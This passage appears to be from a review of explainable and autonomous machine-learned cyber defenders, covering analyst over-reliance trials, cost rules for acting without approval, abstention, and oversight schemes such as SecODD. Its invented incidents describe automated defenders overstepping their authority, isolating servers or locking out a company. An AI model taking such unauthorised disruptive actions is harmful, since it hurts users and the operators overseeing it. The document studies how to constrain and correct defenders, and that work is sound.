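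The analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 promoted cases where it gave a definite verdict. The study doesn't report how many of those verdicts were correct. Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that they had started from a "false premise" that the model's reasons would help with triage. The analysts had several detectors, which often contradicted each other, and could look at the suspicious file itself, so working out one detector's reasoning was rarely the quickest way to get an answer. However, the test put the chart at a disadvantage, because the chart was in a menu in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training session.

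### Whether explanations produce understanding

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a Norwegian SOC. They showed each person two alerts about a network scan, one from a hand-written signature and one from a neural network. They presented the neural network's alert first without an explanation and then with the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest.

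Participants found the signature easy to understand. Some also valued the feature lists, and one said they pointed to values "I never would have thought of checking". But participants didn't expect either kind of alert to save them time, and they didn't think the learned alerts explained enough to support a decision. Many wanted to know more about the model as a whole. They also suggested that alerts include the model's past performance.

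The interviews recorded people's opinions of the explanations but did not test their understanding. The second feature on the SHAP list was a "time to live" value of 254. Jacobs and colleagues found that another network model used this counter as a shortcut. An analyst who concludes that 254 is a sign of an attack may have learned a quirk of the dataset.

Mink and colleagues described four kinds of explanation to their 18 participants. Sixteen thought that similar examples would help, 16 thought the item's history would, 15 thought highlighted features would, and 14 thought a confidence score would. These are predictions, and many participants had not used such tools. Participants wanted explanations both to check the model and to understand attacks, which call for different information. A list of features may help someone check the model, but to understand an attack, participants wanted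 to know about related incidents, who might be behind it and what to block. Some feared that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives a more worrying reason to separate trust from understanding. The study surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24, and found that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst reckoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, but that is true only if the analyst can recognise the other 40%. A plausible explanation could therefore increase people's trust in a less accurate defender when their trust should fall.

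### How well analysts explain their own decisions

Knowing how well people explain their security decisions helps in deciding how good a machine-learned defence's explanations must be. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts 30 minutes to decide, without AI, whether each of six past alarms from their own SOC was real and to explain why. Three reviewers accepted an explanation if the decision was correct and the explanation either showed that the analyst understood the cause or could be used by another analyst.

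The analysts made 72 judgements about six alarms. They got 60 right (83%) but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those (37%). The paper is inconsistent about whether one of the alarms was real. With that alarm excluded, the analysts were right 85% of the time.

The gap between correct verdicts and valid reasons was widest for an alarm set off by permitted traffic from a company's software developers. Eleven analysts correctly called it false, but only one gave a valid reason. Some said only that it felt normal. For other alarms, some analysts just copied the monitoring software's output. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one of the weakest came from someone with more than ten years in IT.

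Some analysts may have known the reason but written it down badly, since they had about five minutes per alarm and no reward for doing well. The study also covers only one SOC. Still, it is evidence that people can make correct decisions without being able to state their reasons. These analysts seem to have relied on a feel for what was normal on their network.

Requiring every automated verdict to come with its true cause would therefore hold the software to a higher standard than these analysts met. One reason to do so is that a classifier repeats its mistake on every similar file at every customer, while an analyst's bad habit affects only one queue of alerts. Another is that colleagues can ask an analyst follow-up questions, which they can't do with a list of features.

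### Whether analysts catch wrong verdicts

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect output from an AI system, or letting it make decisions it shouldn't. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to give analysts some wrong verdicts.

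In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's agent for sorting emails reported by employees. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 real emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short rationale. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The other 59 analysts got the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know that an AI was involved.

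The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing the verdict on certain emails and attaching a rationale that suited the content. For example, he gave a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 the rationale from a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged correctly with verdict and rationale | Judged correctly by control group |
|---|---|---|---|
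| Malicious | Right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Analysts over-relied on the agent only when its verdict was "not malicious", which seems to have reassured them. A "malicious" verdict seems to have prompted them to investigate, since they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

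The same reassurance made them better at recognising harmless emails. Suppose an analyst reviews 20 emails that the agent has cleared, 19 of them correctly. At the trial's rates, the agent's help prevents four false alarms (21% of 19) but causes 0.29 more missed attacks. Relying on the agent is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms. If drift left only 16 of the 20 clearances correct, and analysts trusted the agent as much as before, that threshold would fall to about three. One stolen password can easily do more harm than 14 false alarms that each take a few minutes.

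Analysts who reviewed the emails that the agent cleared caught 54% of the wrong clearances. Bono argues that this review has little point because the analysts usually agree with the agent, but without it, all the agent's misses would get past this stage.

Analysts saw the rationale together with the verdict, so the trial can't show how much of the harm came from the rationale. The verdict "not malicious" might have had the same effect on its own. Including a group that saw verdicts without rationales would have settled this. Researchers can also ask participants for a judgement before and after they read the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a controlled comparison of four ways to explain alerts, counts how often participants change their minds after reading an explanation. That count is useful only if it separates the people an explanation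 corrected from those it misled.

There are good reasons to think that rationales can mislead. A rationale that mentions only the features supporting the verdict draws attention away from the others, and a busy analyst who sees a plausible reason may stop looking. Outside security, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) cites a finding by Schemmer and colleagues that explanations tend to increase reliance on AI advice. Nyre-Yu and colleagues report an earlier experiment with a broader group, in which people often agreed with a malware model whatever the explanation showed.

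Field results need the same care. Bono cites earlier studies in which language-model assistants made security staff faster and more accurate. Average speed and accuracy can improve even while analysts catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes, because its correct verdicts far outnumber its wrong ones.

### Ways to reduce over-reliance

One remedy is evidence that the reader can check. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, crowd workers rated the accuracy of a chatbot's claims about a dataset. Some claims had citations that opened a window showing the analysis steps and their results. Participants rated wrong claims as less accurate with these citations than with program code or no explanation, and correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. Code also lets a reader check a claim, but it takes more effort to read. Good explanations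 should have the effect that the citations had, but the participants were not security analysts, and the study measured how accurate the claims seemed to them.

Another remedy is to present competing hypotheses. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool for investigating intrusion alerts. In its user study, analysts saw the evidence for and against each type of attack but got no recommendation. For a suspicious email, such evidence might be that the sender's domain is a week old, but that the recipient had ordered something from the company it claims to be from. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people over-relied on an AI less when given reasons its answer might be wrong than when given reasons in its favour. According to *ContextBuddy*, however, delaying a recommendation to make analysts think first can lead experienced ones to ignore good advice.

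An analyst can't tell from an overall error rate which email to doubt. Bono's participants knew that about 1 in 20 of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, but they still missed nearly half of the planted errors. A separate probability for each email could help, if the probabilities were accurate. Nyre-Yu and colleagues found that the three people who maintained their classifier all wanted a confidence figure, but one researcher told Mink and colleagues that a 72% confidence score makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer.

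The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the reader's job and available time. Analysts overloaded with alerts skip some and overlook threats, a problem called alert fatigue. Rastogi and colleagues cite figures of 3,832 alerts a day for an average security operations centre, of which staff ignore 62%. If each alert came with an explanation that took 30 seconds to read, staff would need about 32 hours a day to read them all. The analysts Rastogi and colleagues interviewed wanted a short summary and a next step during triage, and more detail when investigating or writing a report. Specialists who search for hidden intruders wanted to see how the model worked.

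From these interviews, Rastogi and colleagues drew a curve on which trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much. They coded interview remarks as high or low trust, so the curve's peak shows how much detail analysts say would make them trust a defender most. Analysts might make their best decisions with a different amount. Short explanations may also leave out the detail that would have exposed a mistake. A triage summary should probably include the strongest evidence against the verdict, even if there is room for only one line.

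### Accuracy and context instead of explanations

Some of this evidence suggests that a defender with fewer errors and better information about their own network would help operators more than explanations would. In Bono's trial, analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent had flagged found 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute as the control group. He attributes 83% of that gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

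Context may also help people understand an alert more than explanations do. Eight of the 12 analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study correctly explained an alarm caused by a routine vulnerability scan, helped by a company database that identified the scanning machine. For other alarms, analysts complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the database. Eriksson and Grov's participants likewise asked which machines the SOC was meant to protect and where its sensors were.

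Eriksson and Grov reply that the more accurate model isn't always the better choice. If 100 alerts take ten minutes each, staff spend 1,000 minutes on them, while 150 clearer alerts at five minutes each take 750. Their point holds as long as the clearer model doesn't also miss more attacks.

A larger difficulty is that a model may be less accurate on the operator's network than it was in testing. This was true of the models that Jacobs and colleagues examined, and an explanation method helped to reveal why. Accuracy can also mislead if measured on the wrong task. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports that a change made a detector better at ranking each employee's activities by how suspicious they are, but warns that this doesn't show there would be fewer false accusations at the threshold an employer uses.

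For an analyst with a few minutes per alert, accuracy and context seem more important than explanations. The case for prioritising them is weaker for the people who maintain the model. The maintainers whom Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed look for wrong predictions, decide the correct answers and choose which files to add to the training data. Knowing which features led to a mistake could help them decide what kind of file to add.

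### Loss of analyst skill

An analyst who mostly confirms a defender's verdicts gets less practice at judging alerts alone. Moosmann and colleagues' participants relied on a feel for normal traffic, which presumably comes from handling many routine alarms, and these are the first alarms that an operator would hand over to software. If that feel fades, analysts will be worse at noticing when the defender is wrong and less able to take over if it fails. Explanations might instead help build this skill. One of Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees thought they could teach junior staff as an experienced colleague does.

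Both effects are plausible, but none of these studies tested analysts without the tool before and after months of using it. An operator could run that test with few resources. Every few months, analysts would judge a set of old alerts with known answers without seeing the tool's verdicts, then judge a similar set with verdicts shown, some of them deliberately wrong. A falling score on the first set would point to a loss of skill. If that score held steady but analysts caught fewer of the wrong verdicts, over-reliance would be the more likely problem.

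## When a defender may act without asking

An analyst can stop a wrong verdict from doing harm only if the defender waits for the analyst's decision, but waiting gives a real attacker more time. Operators therefore have to decide which response actions a defender may take alone.

It is clearer to define a defender's authority as a set of permitted actions on permitted assets (machines, accounts and data) under stated conditions. People often use a single level of autonomy instead, from "manual" to "fully autonomous", but one level can't describe a defender that is allowed to isolate any laptop at any hour and to disconnect the payroll server only in a declared emergency. An auditor can also check a logged action against a list of permissions more easily than against a label such as "level 3".

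### Approval, supervision and review

For each permitted action, the operator also chooses when a person gets involved. If the action needs prior approval, the defender proposes it and waits for somebody to agree. This prevents the harm from a wrong action if the person notices the mistake, but automation bias makes that less likely.

Under supervision, the defender acts at once and a person who is watching can stop or reverse the action. This works only if the harm builds up more slowly than the person reacts. Isolating a laptop for ten minutes only annoys its user, but nobody can react in time to stop an instant deletion. One compromise is to have isolation expire after 15 minutes unless somebody confirms it, so that a false alarm on Friday night doesn't disconnect a server for the weekend. But if nobody is on duty, the expiry will also reconnect an infected machine.

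After reviewing an action, the operator can change a threshold or withdraw a permission before the next one, but it is too late to prevent harm from the action itself. Review after the event therefore suits frequent actions that do little harm when mistaken and are easy to reverse.

### How fast attackers move

The case for letting a defender act alone rests on speed. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time in criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Breakout time is the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system, after which isolating the first machine no longer contains the attack. The company calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024.

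Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then hand their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. An alert about minor malware that could once wait a few hours may now be the only warning of a ransomware attack.

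KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 investigations. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes one criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. An intruder with a stolen login may never need to move to a second machine, and breakout time doesn't cover intrusions without that move.

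A SOC that takes an hour to answer a request for approval would be too slow for the average intrusion in CrowdStrike's figures. The defender has less than the full breakout time to respond, because breakout time is counted from the intruder's first access and the first alert comes later. The damage from a delay has also become harder to repair, since ransomware groups now deliberately destroy backups, according to Kutscher.

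All these figures come from companies that sell security services, and they cover only the intrusions those companies saw. The most dramatic figures describe the fastest cases. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. If an intruder has been inside for four months, a ten-minute delay to phone the server's owner will rarely matter. The argument that a defender must act quickly is strongest when there are fresh signs of ransomware or a stolen account.

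### Why approval is worth waiting for

The case for prior approval is that a defender often lacks the facts that would show an alarm to be false. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) gives examples from factories. An engineer who loads new instructions onto a machine's controller may use the same software as a saboteur. The two differ in timing, the order of events and whether anyone authorised the work. A remote login at midnight may be overtime maintenance or a stolen password. A person can ring the engineer to check, but a defender without the maintenance schedule can only estimate which explanation is more likely.

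A defender's mistake can also do as much harm as an attack. Ghanem points out that blocking one suspicious connection in a factory may halt production, and that some old controllers become unstable if security software merely scans them. In the test by Nyberg and colleagues, several automated defenders did more damage than the attacker.

### A rule based on costs

Both arguments are about expected losses, so a single rule can take account of both. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, C_wrong the cost of acting when there is no attack, and C_delay the extra loss from waiting for a person when there is one. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_delay. Acting is cheaper when:

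p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_delay)

This has the same form as the rule for setting a separate threshold for each action. But the alternative to acting is now asking somebody instead of doing nothing, so C_delay includes only the harm done before the answer arrives.

In an invented example, wrongly isolating a laptop costs 200, because an employee loses an hour or two of work, and waiting during a real attack costs 50,000. The defender should isolate the laptop whenever p, the probability of a real attack, is above 200/50,200, or about 0.4%. At that threshold, the policy breaks even although about 249 of every 250 isolations are mistakes. If wrongly isolating a production server costs 100,000 and waiting still costs 50,000, p must be above 100,000/150,000, or about 67%.

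C_delay depends on staffing as well as on the attacker. Suppose an attack that spreads from the server costs 100,000, and half of attackers would spread before an analyst answers. C_delay is then 50,000, as in the example. If the operator hires enough staff that only one attacker in ten would spread before an analyst answers, C_delay falls to 10,000 and the threshold rises to 91%. If nobody works at night and every attacker would spread by morning, C_delay is 100,000 and the threshold is 50%. A defender could therefore reasonably have more authority at night than during the day, though its mistakes would also last longer then, which raises C_wrong.

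Milder actions often make the choice easier. The table adds one for the production server, again with invented costs.

| Choice | Loss if it is a false alarm | Loss if the attack is real | Expected loss at p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 0 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Block new outgoing connections | 10,000 | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| Isolate the server | 100,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

With these costs, waiting is best when p is below 25%, blocking new connections between 25% and 82%, and full isolation above 82%. A defender that could only isolate or wait would isolate the server at 70%, even though blocking new connections would cost much less.

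### When the probability is wrong

The rule assumes that the operator can estimate both kinds of loss fairly accurately, that the person who answers a request for approval will decide correctly, and that acting stops the attack. It also assumes that the costs of separate actions simply add up. Isolating 5,000 laptops one at a time over a year might cost 5,000 × 200, or 1,000,000. Isolating them all on the same morning would cost far more, because the company would stop working. Operators can limit this risk by capping the number of machines that a defender may isolate in an hour without approval.

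The most important assumption is that p is calibrated, meaning it matches how often attacks are under way. Suppose a defender reports a 90% chance that the production server is under attack when the true chance is 50%. It isolates the server at an expected loss of 50,000, when waiting would have had an expected loss of 25,000.

Calibration is especially hard to check at low thresholds. If an operator investigates 1,000 alerts that scored about 0.4% and finds four real attacks, the scores look perfectly calibrated. But with so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%. At 0.1%, isolating the laptop would lose money on average.

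An attacker can also undermine calibration deliberately, lowering p to avoid containment or raising it to make the defender disconnect healthy machines. At a threshold of 0.4%, a harmless file that looks slightly suspicious is enough to disconnect a laptop, and the attacker could plant it on every laptop at once. The attacker can also time this for when C_wrong is highest, such as the last hour before a payroll deadline. A calibration test on last month's alerts doesn't protect against this, because the attacker wasn't manipulating those alerts. Raising the threshold helps only if a higher score is harder to fake. It is safer to require two pieces of evidence from separate sources that one intruder is unlikely to control both of, and to cap the number of actions.

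### Abstaining on unfamiliar files

Drift makes a classifier's probabilities unreliable even without an attacker. A classifier that must split all its confidence between "malicious" and "benign" may assign 95% to one of them even when a file resembles neither. A defender that can abstain can pass such files to a person instead of deciding.

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues presented Transcend in 2017. It determines when to abstain using a method based on conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that compares a new example with known ones.

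1. Choose a measure of how unusual a file is for a given class. For example, a file that the model places close to the boundary between malicious and benign is unusual for either class.
2. Calculate this measure for a set of files with known labels, called the calibration set.
3. When a new file arrives and the classifier calls it malware, find the share of known malware that is at least as unusual. Statisticians call this share a p-value, but it is not the probability of an attack.
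4. If the share is below a threshold for that class, reject the classifier's verdict and set the file aside.

Suppose the calibration set contains 200 malicious files and only four of them (2%) are at least as unusual as the new file. With a threshold of 5%, the defender abstains, even if the classifier reported 95% confidence. The developer chooses the thresholds on the calibration set, for instance by rejecting no more than a fixed share of files and maximizing accuracy on the rest.

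Jordaney and colleagues tested the method on Android and Windows malware and reported that it raised a warning before the ageing classifiers began making consistently poor decisions. The original version was slow because it had to retrain the classifier many times to measure how unusual each training file was. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2022) developed two faster versions and tested them on Android apps spanning five years. The faster versions matched or outperformed the original, and the method rejected doubtful verdicts better than earlier approaches did.

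If new files come from the same mixture as the calibration set, a 5% threshold will reject about 5% of each class. Under drift this no longer holds, and a rising rejection rate is a useful warning. But the method detects only files that are unusual by its chosen measure. If that measure is distance from the boundary, a new kind of malware that the model places deep among the benign files will look like a typical benign file, and the defender will accept the wrong verdict.

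Abstention also needs people to handle the rejected cases. If a defender checks 10,000 new files a day and rejects 5%, people must handle 500. Raff and Nicholas cite ten hours for characterising one malicious file, so full analysis could take up to 5,000 hours a day. Most rejected files would therefore get a brief look or none, and the operator must decide whether they may run in the meantime. The cost rule can't settle this in the usual way, because the defender has no reliable p for these files.

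### C-MADF's escalation score

A defender that takes several steps needs a way to decide at each step whether to continue alone. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes a system for this called C-MADF. The system first searches old telemetry for causal links by testing which variables remain related after it accounts for others. It then combines these links with a predefined list of investigation stages to make a map of permitted steps. The defender can't go from a first alert to "threat mitigated" without gathering the required evidence.

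Two reinforcement-learning agents then choose among the permitted steps. Training rewards the "Blue" agent mainly for stopping threats and the "Red" agent mainly for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. The Red agent serves as a check on the Blue agent, not as an attacker. If the two disagree by more than a set amount, C-MADF refers the case to a person.

It also refers the case if an "Explainability–Transparency Score" (ETS) is too low. The score is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

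ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

Clarity is high when a few features account for the recommendation and small changes to the input don't alter it. Completeness is high when the training history includes many similar situations. Confidence is high when the recommended action scores well above the alternatives and the two agents agree. Zhang and colleagues intend the system to be allowed to act on its own when scores are high, to gather more evidence when they are middling, and to refer the decision to a person when they are low.

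An average can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a case with clarity 0.9, completeness 0.3 and confidence 0.9 scores 0.7, and so does a case with 0.7 on all three. The defender has hardly any relevant experience in the first case, but a single threshold can't separate the two. Some components also conflict, since clarity is higher when an explanation concentrates on a few features and completeness is higher when it uses a variety. The score leaves out how much harm a wrong action would do, so the operator would need different thresholds for a laptop and a production server.

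The published procedure calculates the ETS after simulating or executing the chosen action. In an implementation that executes the action, the person would get the case too late to prevent the harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices recorded in a laboratory. C-MADF caught 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of benign cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. Its false-positive rate rose to 59.4% without the causal map, 21.2% without the Red agent and 25.1% without the Blue agent.

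These are good detection results, but they don't show that the defender asks at the right times. The reported precision of 0.997 implies that roughly 85% of the test cases were attacks. If 1% were attacks and the other rates stayed the same, only about 35% of the alarms would be right. The paper reports no figures for the ETS. It says that high scores coincide with strong evidence and agreement between the agents, but agreement is one of the inputs to the score. A better test would count how many wrong actions the score sent to a person and how many correct ones it delayed.

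Zhang and colleagues also prove that a gate which can only block disruptive actions never increases the number of wrong ones. This is true even of a gate that blocks everything. Whether a gate is worth having depends on how many right actions it delays and how much harm each delay does.

### Catalogues of safe actions

An operator can also limit a defender's authority by writing out each action in advance. Ghanem proposes a catalogue of such actions for factories and other industrial sites. "Block suspicious traffic" is too vague to be an entry, because it doesn't specify which connections, for how long or with whose approval. His example of a well-defined action is to increase passive logging on one production cell's gateway for 30 minutes. The table fills in the catalogue's fields for that action and a riskier one, using mostly invented details.

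| Field | More logging on a gateway | Restricting commands to controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Gateway of production cell 2 | One engineering workstation and the controllers it programs |
| Security benefit | Better evidence about a suspicious session | Keeps an intruder from reprogramming the controllers |
| Side effect | Uses more storage | Engineers can't make urgent changes |
| Approval | None | Shift supervisor |
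| Longest duration | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Rollback | Return to normal logging | Restore the earlier access rules |
| Audit fields | Time, evidence and result | Time, evidence, result and approver |

A separate program, which Ghanem calls a safety shield, checks each proposed action before execution. If an action breaks a fixed constraint, the shield replaces it with a fallback, such as leaving everything as it is. The constraints include never scanning fragile controllers and never changing a plant's safety systems without authorisation. Ghanem also penalises unsafe actions in the learning agent's reward, but he doesn't rely on this because it only makes such actions less likely. The shield should be simpler than the learned agent and independent of it, so that engineers can verify it separately. The fallback is safe for production, but doing nothing may let an attack continue.

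The agent's authority then grows in stages. It trains in a simulation, then moves to the real site, where at first it only gives advice and the operator records which recommendations staff accept or reject. Next it may take passive, reversible actions without approval, such as extra logging or setting up decoys. Actions that could interrupt production still need approval unless the operator has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

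Ghanem simulated 1,000 attacks on a factory with 74 devices. Attackers reached the industrial process in 24.7% of attacks against fixed defences, 7.1% against rules that tightened security at set thresholds, and 3.3% against the learned agent. The agent raised 11 false alarms a day, and the threshold rules raised 22. The simulation assumed reliable telemetry from the most important machines. All the strategies obeyed the same safety constraints, so the comparison measures the effect of the agent's choices, not how much the catalogue or the shield contributed.

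### SecODD's operating domain

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, give the most complete scheme for defining a defender's authority. They borrow a concept from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. For a security defender, they define the domain as a subset of all combinations of four things:

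ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A stands for types of asset, T for periods of time, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for responses. Five types of asset, four periods, three levels of sensitivity and seven responses give 420 combinations, and the operator decides which to authorise. The table summarises the paper's example for a company.

| Dimension | The defender may act alone | The defender may not act alone |
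|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines and isolated accounts | Production accounts with access rights, services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Cancel credentials across the organisation, change policies that affect several customers |

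Some limits in the right-hand column are not absolute. For example, the defender may isolate a production asset if two people approve. A table with one row per dimension also can't express every rule that the definition allows. To allow laptops to be isolated at any time but servers only at night, the operator has to list combinations of asset and time.

The scheme also extends the domain in some circumstances. Strong signs of ransomware, together with recent proof that the monitoring system is intact, might temporarily allow the defender to isolate a production machine. This is sensible in a real attack, but an attacker who can fake the signs of ransomware can also widen the defender's authority. The proof of integrity helps only if it covers the telemetry that the attacker might manipulate.

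Within its domain, the defender is always in one of four control states. Three of them correspond to tiers of obligation for the operator.

| State | What the defender may do | Tier and main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| s0, advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | Tier 1: ordinary AI governance |
| s1, reversible | Act alone if it can undo the action within a set time | Tier 2: risk assessment, override, logging, rollback and update controls |
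| s2, high-impact | Take pre-authorised actions, with compulsory review afterwards | Tier 3: also formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and incident reporting |
| s3, halt | Nothing beyond a minimal safe role | None |

Events such as an alarm, an override or a failed update can move the defender from one state to another. The name "high-impact automated" is slightly misleading, because Kang and colleagues also require two people to approve Tier 3 actions that affect identities, services for customers or policies shared between customers. Those are probably most of the actions an operator would worry about.

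SecODD measures human oversight with a probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr(a qualified person can override within τ | state s, time t)

Here τ is the time allowed. The operator estimates P_int from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, tests of the override channel and confirmation that somebody is on call. This is better than simply stating that "a human is in the loop", because P_int may be 95% at noon and 40% on a holiday. A precise estimate needs a lot of data, though. If staff respond in time in 19 of 20 drills, the estimate is 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. Drills may also overstate P_int, since a real attack can flood the same people with other alerts.

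P_int also measures only whether somebody can intervene in time. If a qualified person is available in time in 95% of cases but recognises only half of the wrong actions, supervision will stop about 48% of them. An operator therefore needs to test whether supervisors recognise planted errors, as well as whether they can intervene in time.

Four engineering requirements support the scheme.

- R1, tamper-evident logging: the operator keeps evidence of each decision where the defender can't rewrite it.
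- R2, human involvement: the interface shows the proposed action, the affected assets, the uncertainty, the likely consequences and the ways to undo or override it.
- R3, rollback: staff rehearse the reversal of every reversible action and document a fallback for every high-impact one. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the defender loses its Tier 2 or Tier 3 authority until it passes a new test.
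- R4, safe halt: a qualified person can stop the defender through at least two independent channels, and stopping it reduces its access rights.

The third requirement lets a defender act without asking only while recent evidence supports it. For example, a defender loses its permission to isolate servers if the latest restoration test fails.

### Two failure scenarios

Kang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two invented incidents. In the first, a Tier 2 defender sees a program renaming large numbers of files on an important application server. This is typical of ransomware, so the defender isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account that the application runs under. The renaming was in fact part of a large data migration that the company had approved, and isolating the server interrupts a service for customers.

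The defender fails the domain check because it had no information about the migration and should have fallen back to the advisory state. It passes the checks on evidence, response time and rollback. The company that deployed the defender is mainly responsible, because it didn't connect the defender to the schedule of changes, but the vendor should also have tested for such cases. In future, the defender must find two independent signs of ransomware before it contains a machine, and its authority will be suspended after repeated false alarms on the same type of asset.

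The classification of this incident is doubtful, and two careful auditors could reach different results from the same facts. Freezing an application's account on a critical system is the paper's example of a high-impact action, which belongs in Tier 3. If an auditor put the incident there, the defender would have needed approval from two people, and the human-involvement check would probably fail as well.

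In the second incident, a Tier 3 defender is allowed to cancel credentials across an organisation. Employees log in with one-time codes that depend on the current time. Maintenance leaves a clock set to the wrong time, so the system rejects valid codes. The defender misclassifies the burst of failed logins as an attack with stolen passwords and locks out many legitimate users.

This defender fails the domain check because it acted during a maintenance fault that its domain didn't cover. It also fails on human involvement because it alerted people only after acting. Kang and colleagues find that it had no signal for maintenance, no test for clock errors and no limit on how many accounts it could affect. They suspend its Tier 3 authority and remove organisation-wide cancellation from the actions it may take alone. When a maintenance or clock warning is active, the defender must either halt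 or only give advice, and the response is limited to milder measures such as slowing login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity.

The paper describes these passes and failures as illustrations. Kang and colleagues applied their criteria to invented facts and did not measure a working SOC. The thresholds, such as having 95% of the required evidence, are defaults that each operator can change. The exercise shows that the scheme can turn an incident into specific findings, but not that operators who adopt it have fewer incidents.

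The second incident also shows how a fixed limit can prevent harm that the cost rule would allow. Suppose that wrongly locking everyone out costs 2,000,000 and that waiting during a real attack costs 500,000. The rule would permit the lockout if p is above 80%. A model that had never seen a clock error might well give the burst of failed codes a 95% chance of being an attack, so the defender would follow the rule correctly and lock out the whole company. A ban on organisation-wide cancellation would prevent this even when p is badly wrong. But in a real attack on every account, the defender would have to wait for two people to agree.

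## Stopping, undoing and correcting a defender

A ban on organisation-wide lockouts limits how much harm a defender can do, but the defender will still make mistakes within its limits. Suppose a defender may isolate servers, and at 14:00 it wrongly isolates a company's payroll server. A new backup program on the server had been rewriting thousands of files, much as ransomware would. People can override a defender in five ways:

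- A veto blocks an action that the defender has proposed but not yet taken.
- A halt stops the defender from taking any more actions.
- A reversal undoes an action, here by reconnecting the server.
- An exception exempts a particular file, account or sender from future verdicts.
- A rollback returns the defender to an earlier model or update.

The speeds in the table are rough estimates and depend on the product.

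| Override | Who can usually use it | Speed | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Analyst on duty, or an automatic check | Immediate, if somebody is watching | Harm from a real attack during the wait |
| Halt | Senior SOC staff | Seconds to minutes | Actions already taken |
| Reversal | The operator's administrators | Seconds to reconnect a machine, hours to restore files | Unsaved work, missed deadlines |
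| Exception | Administrators, sometimes ordinary users | Minutes to hours | Earlier false alarms, or the same mistake about other files |
| Rollback | Often only the vendor | Hours to days | Machines too damaged to receive the older version |

Halting the defender leaves the payroll server isolated, so staff also have to reconnect it. They should halt the defender or add an exception first, because a defender that is still running may isolate the server again as soon as the backup program writes more files. A halt also weakens the network's protection, which an intruder may want, so the operator should decide in advance which simpler defences stay on.

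Reversing a defender's action restores a technical setting but may not restore what people lost in the meantime. Reconnecting the server at 16:00 is too late for a payment that the bank needed by 15:00. If the defender also ended a running process, any data the process held only in memory is lost. After a defender revokes a credential, staff may have to issue a new one and update every program that stored the old one.

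### Controls in existing products

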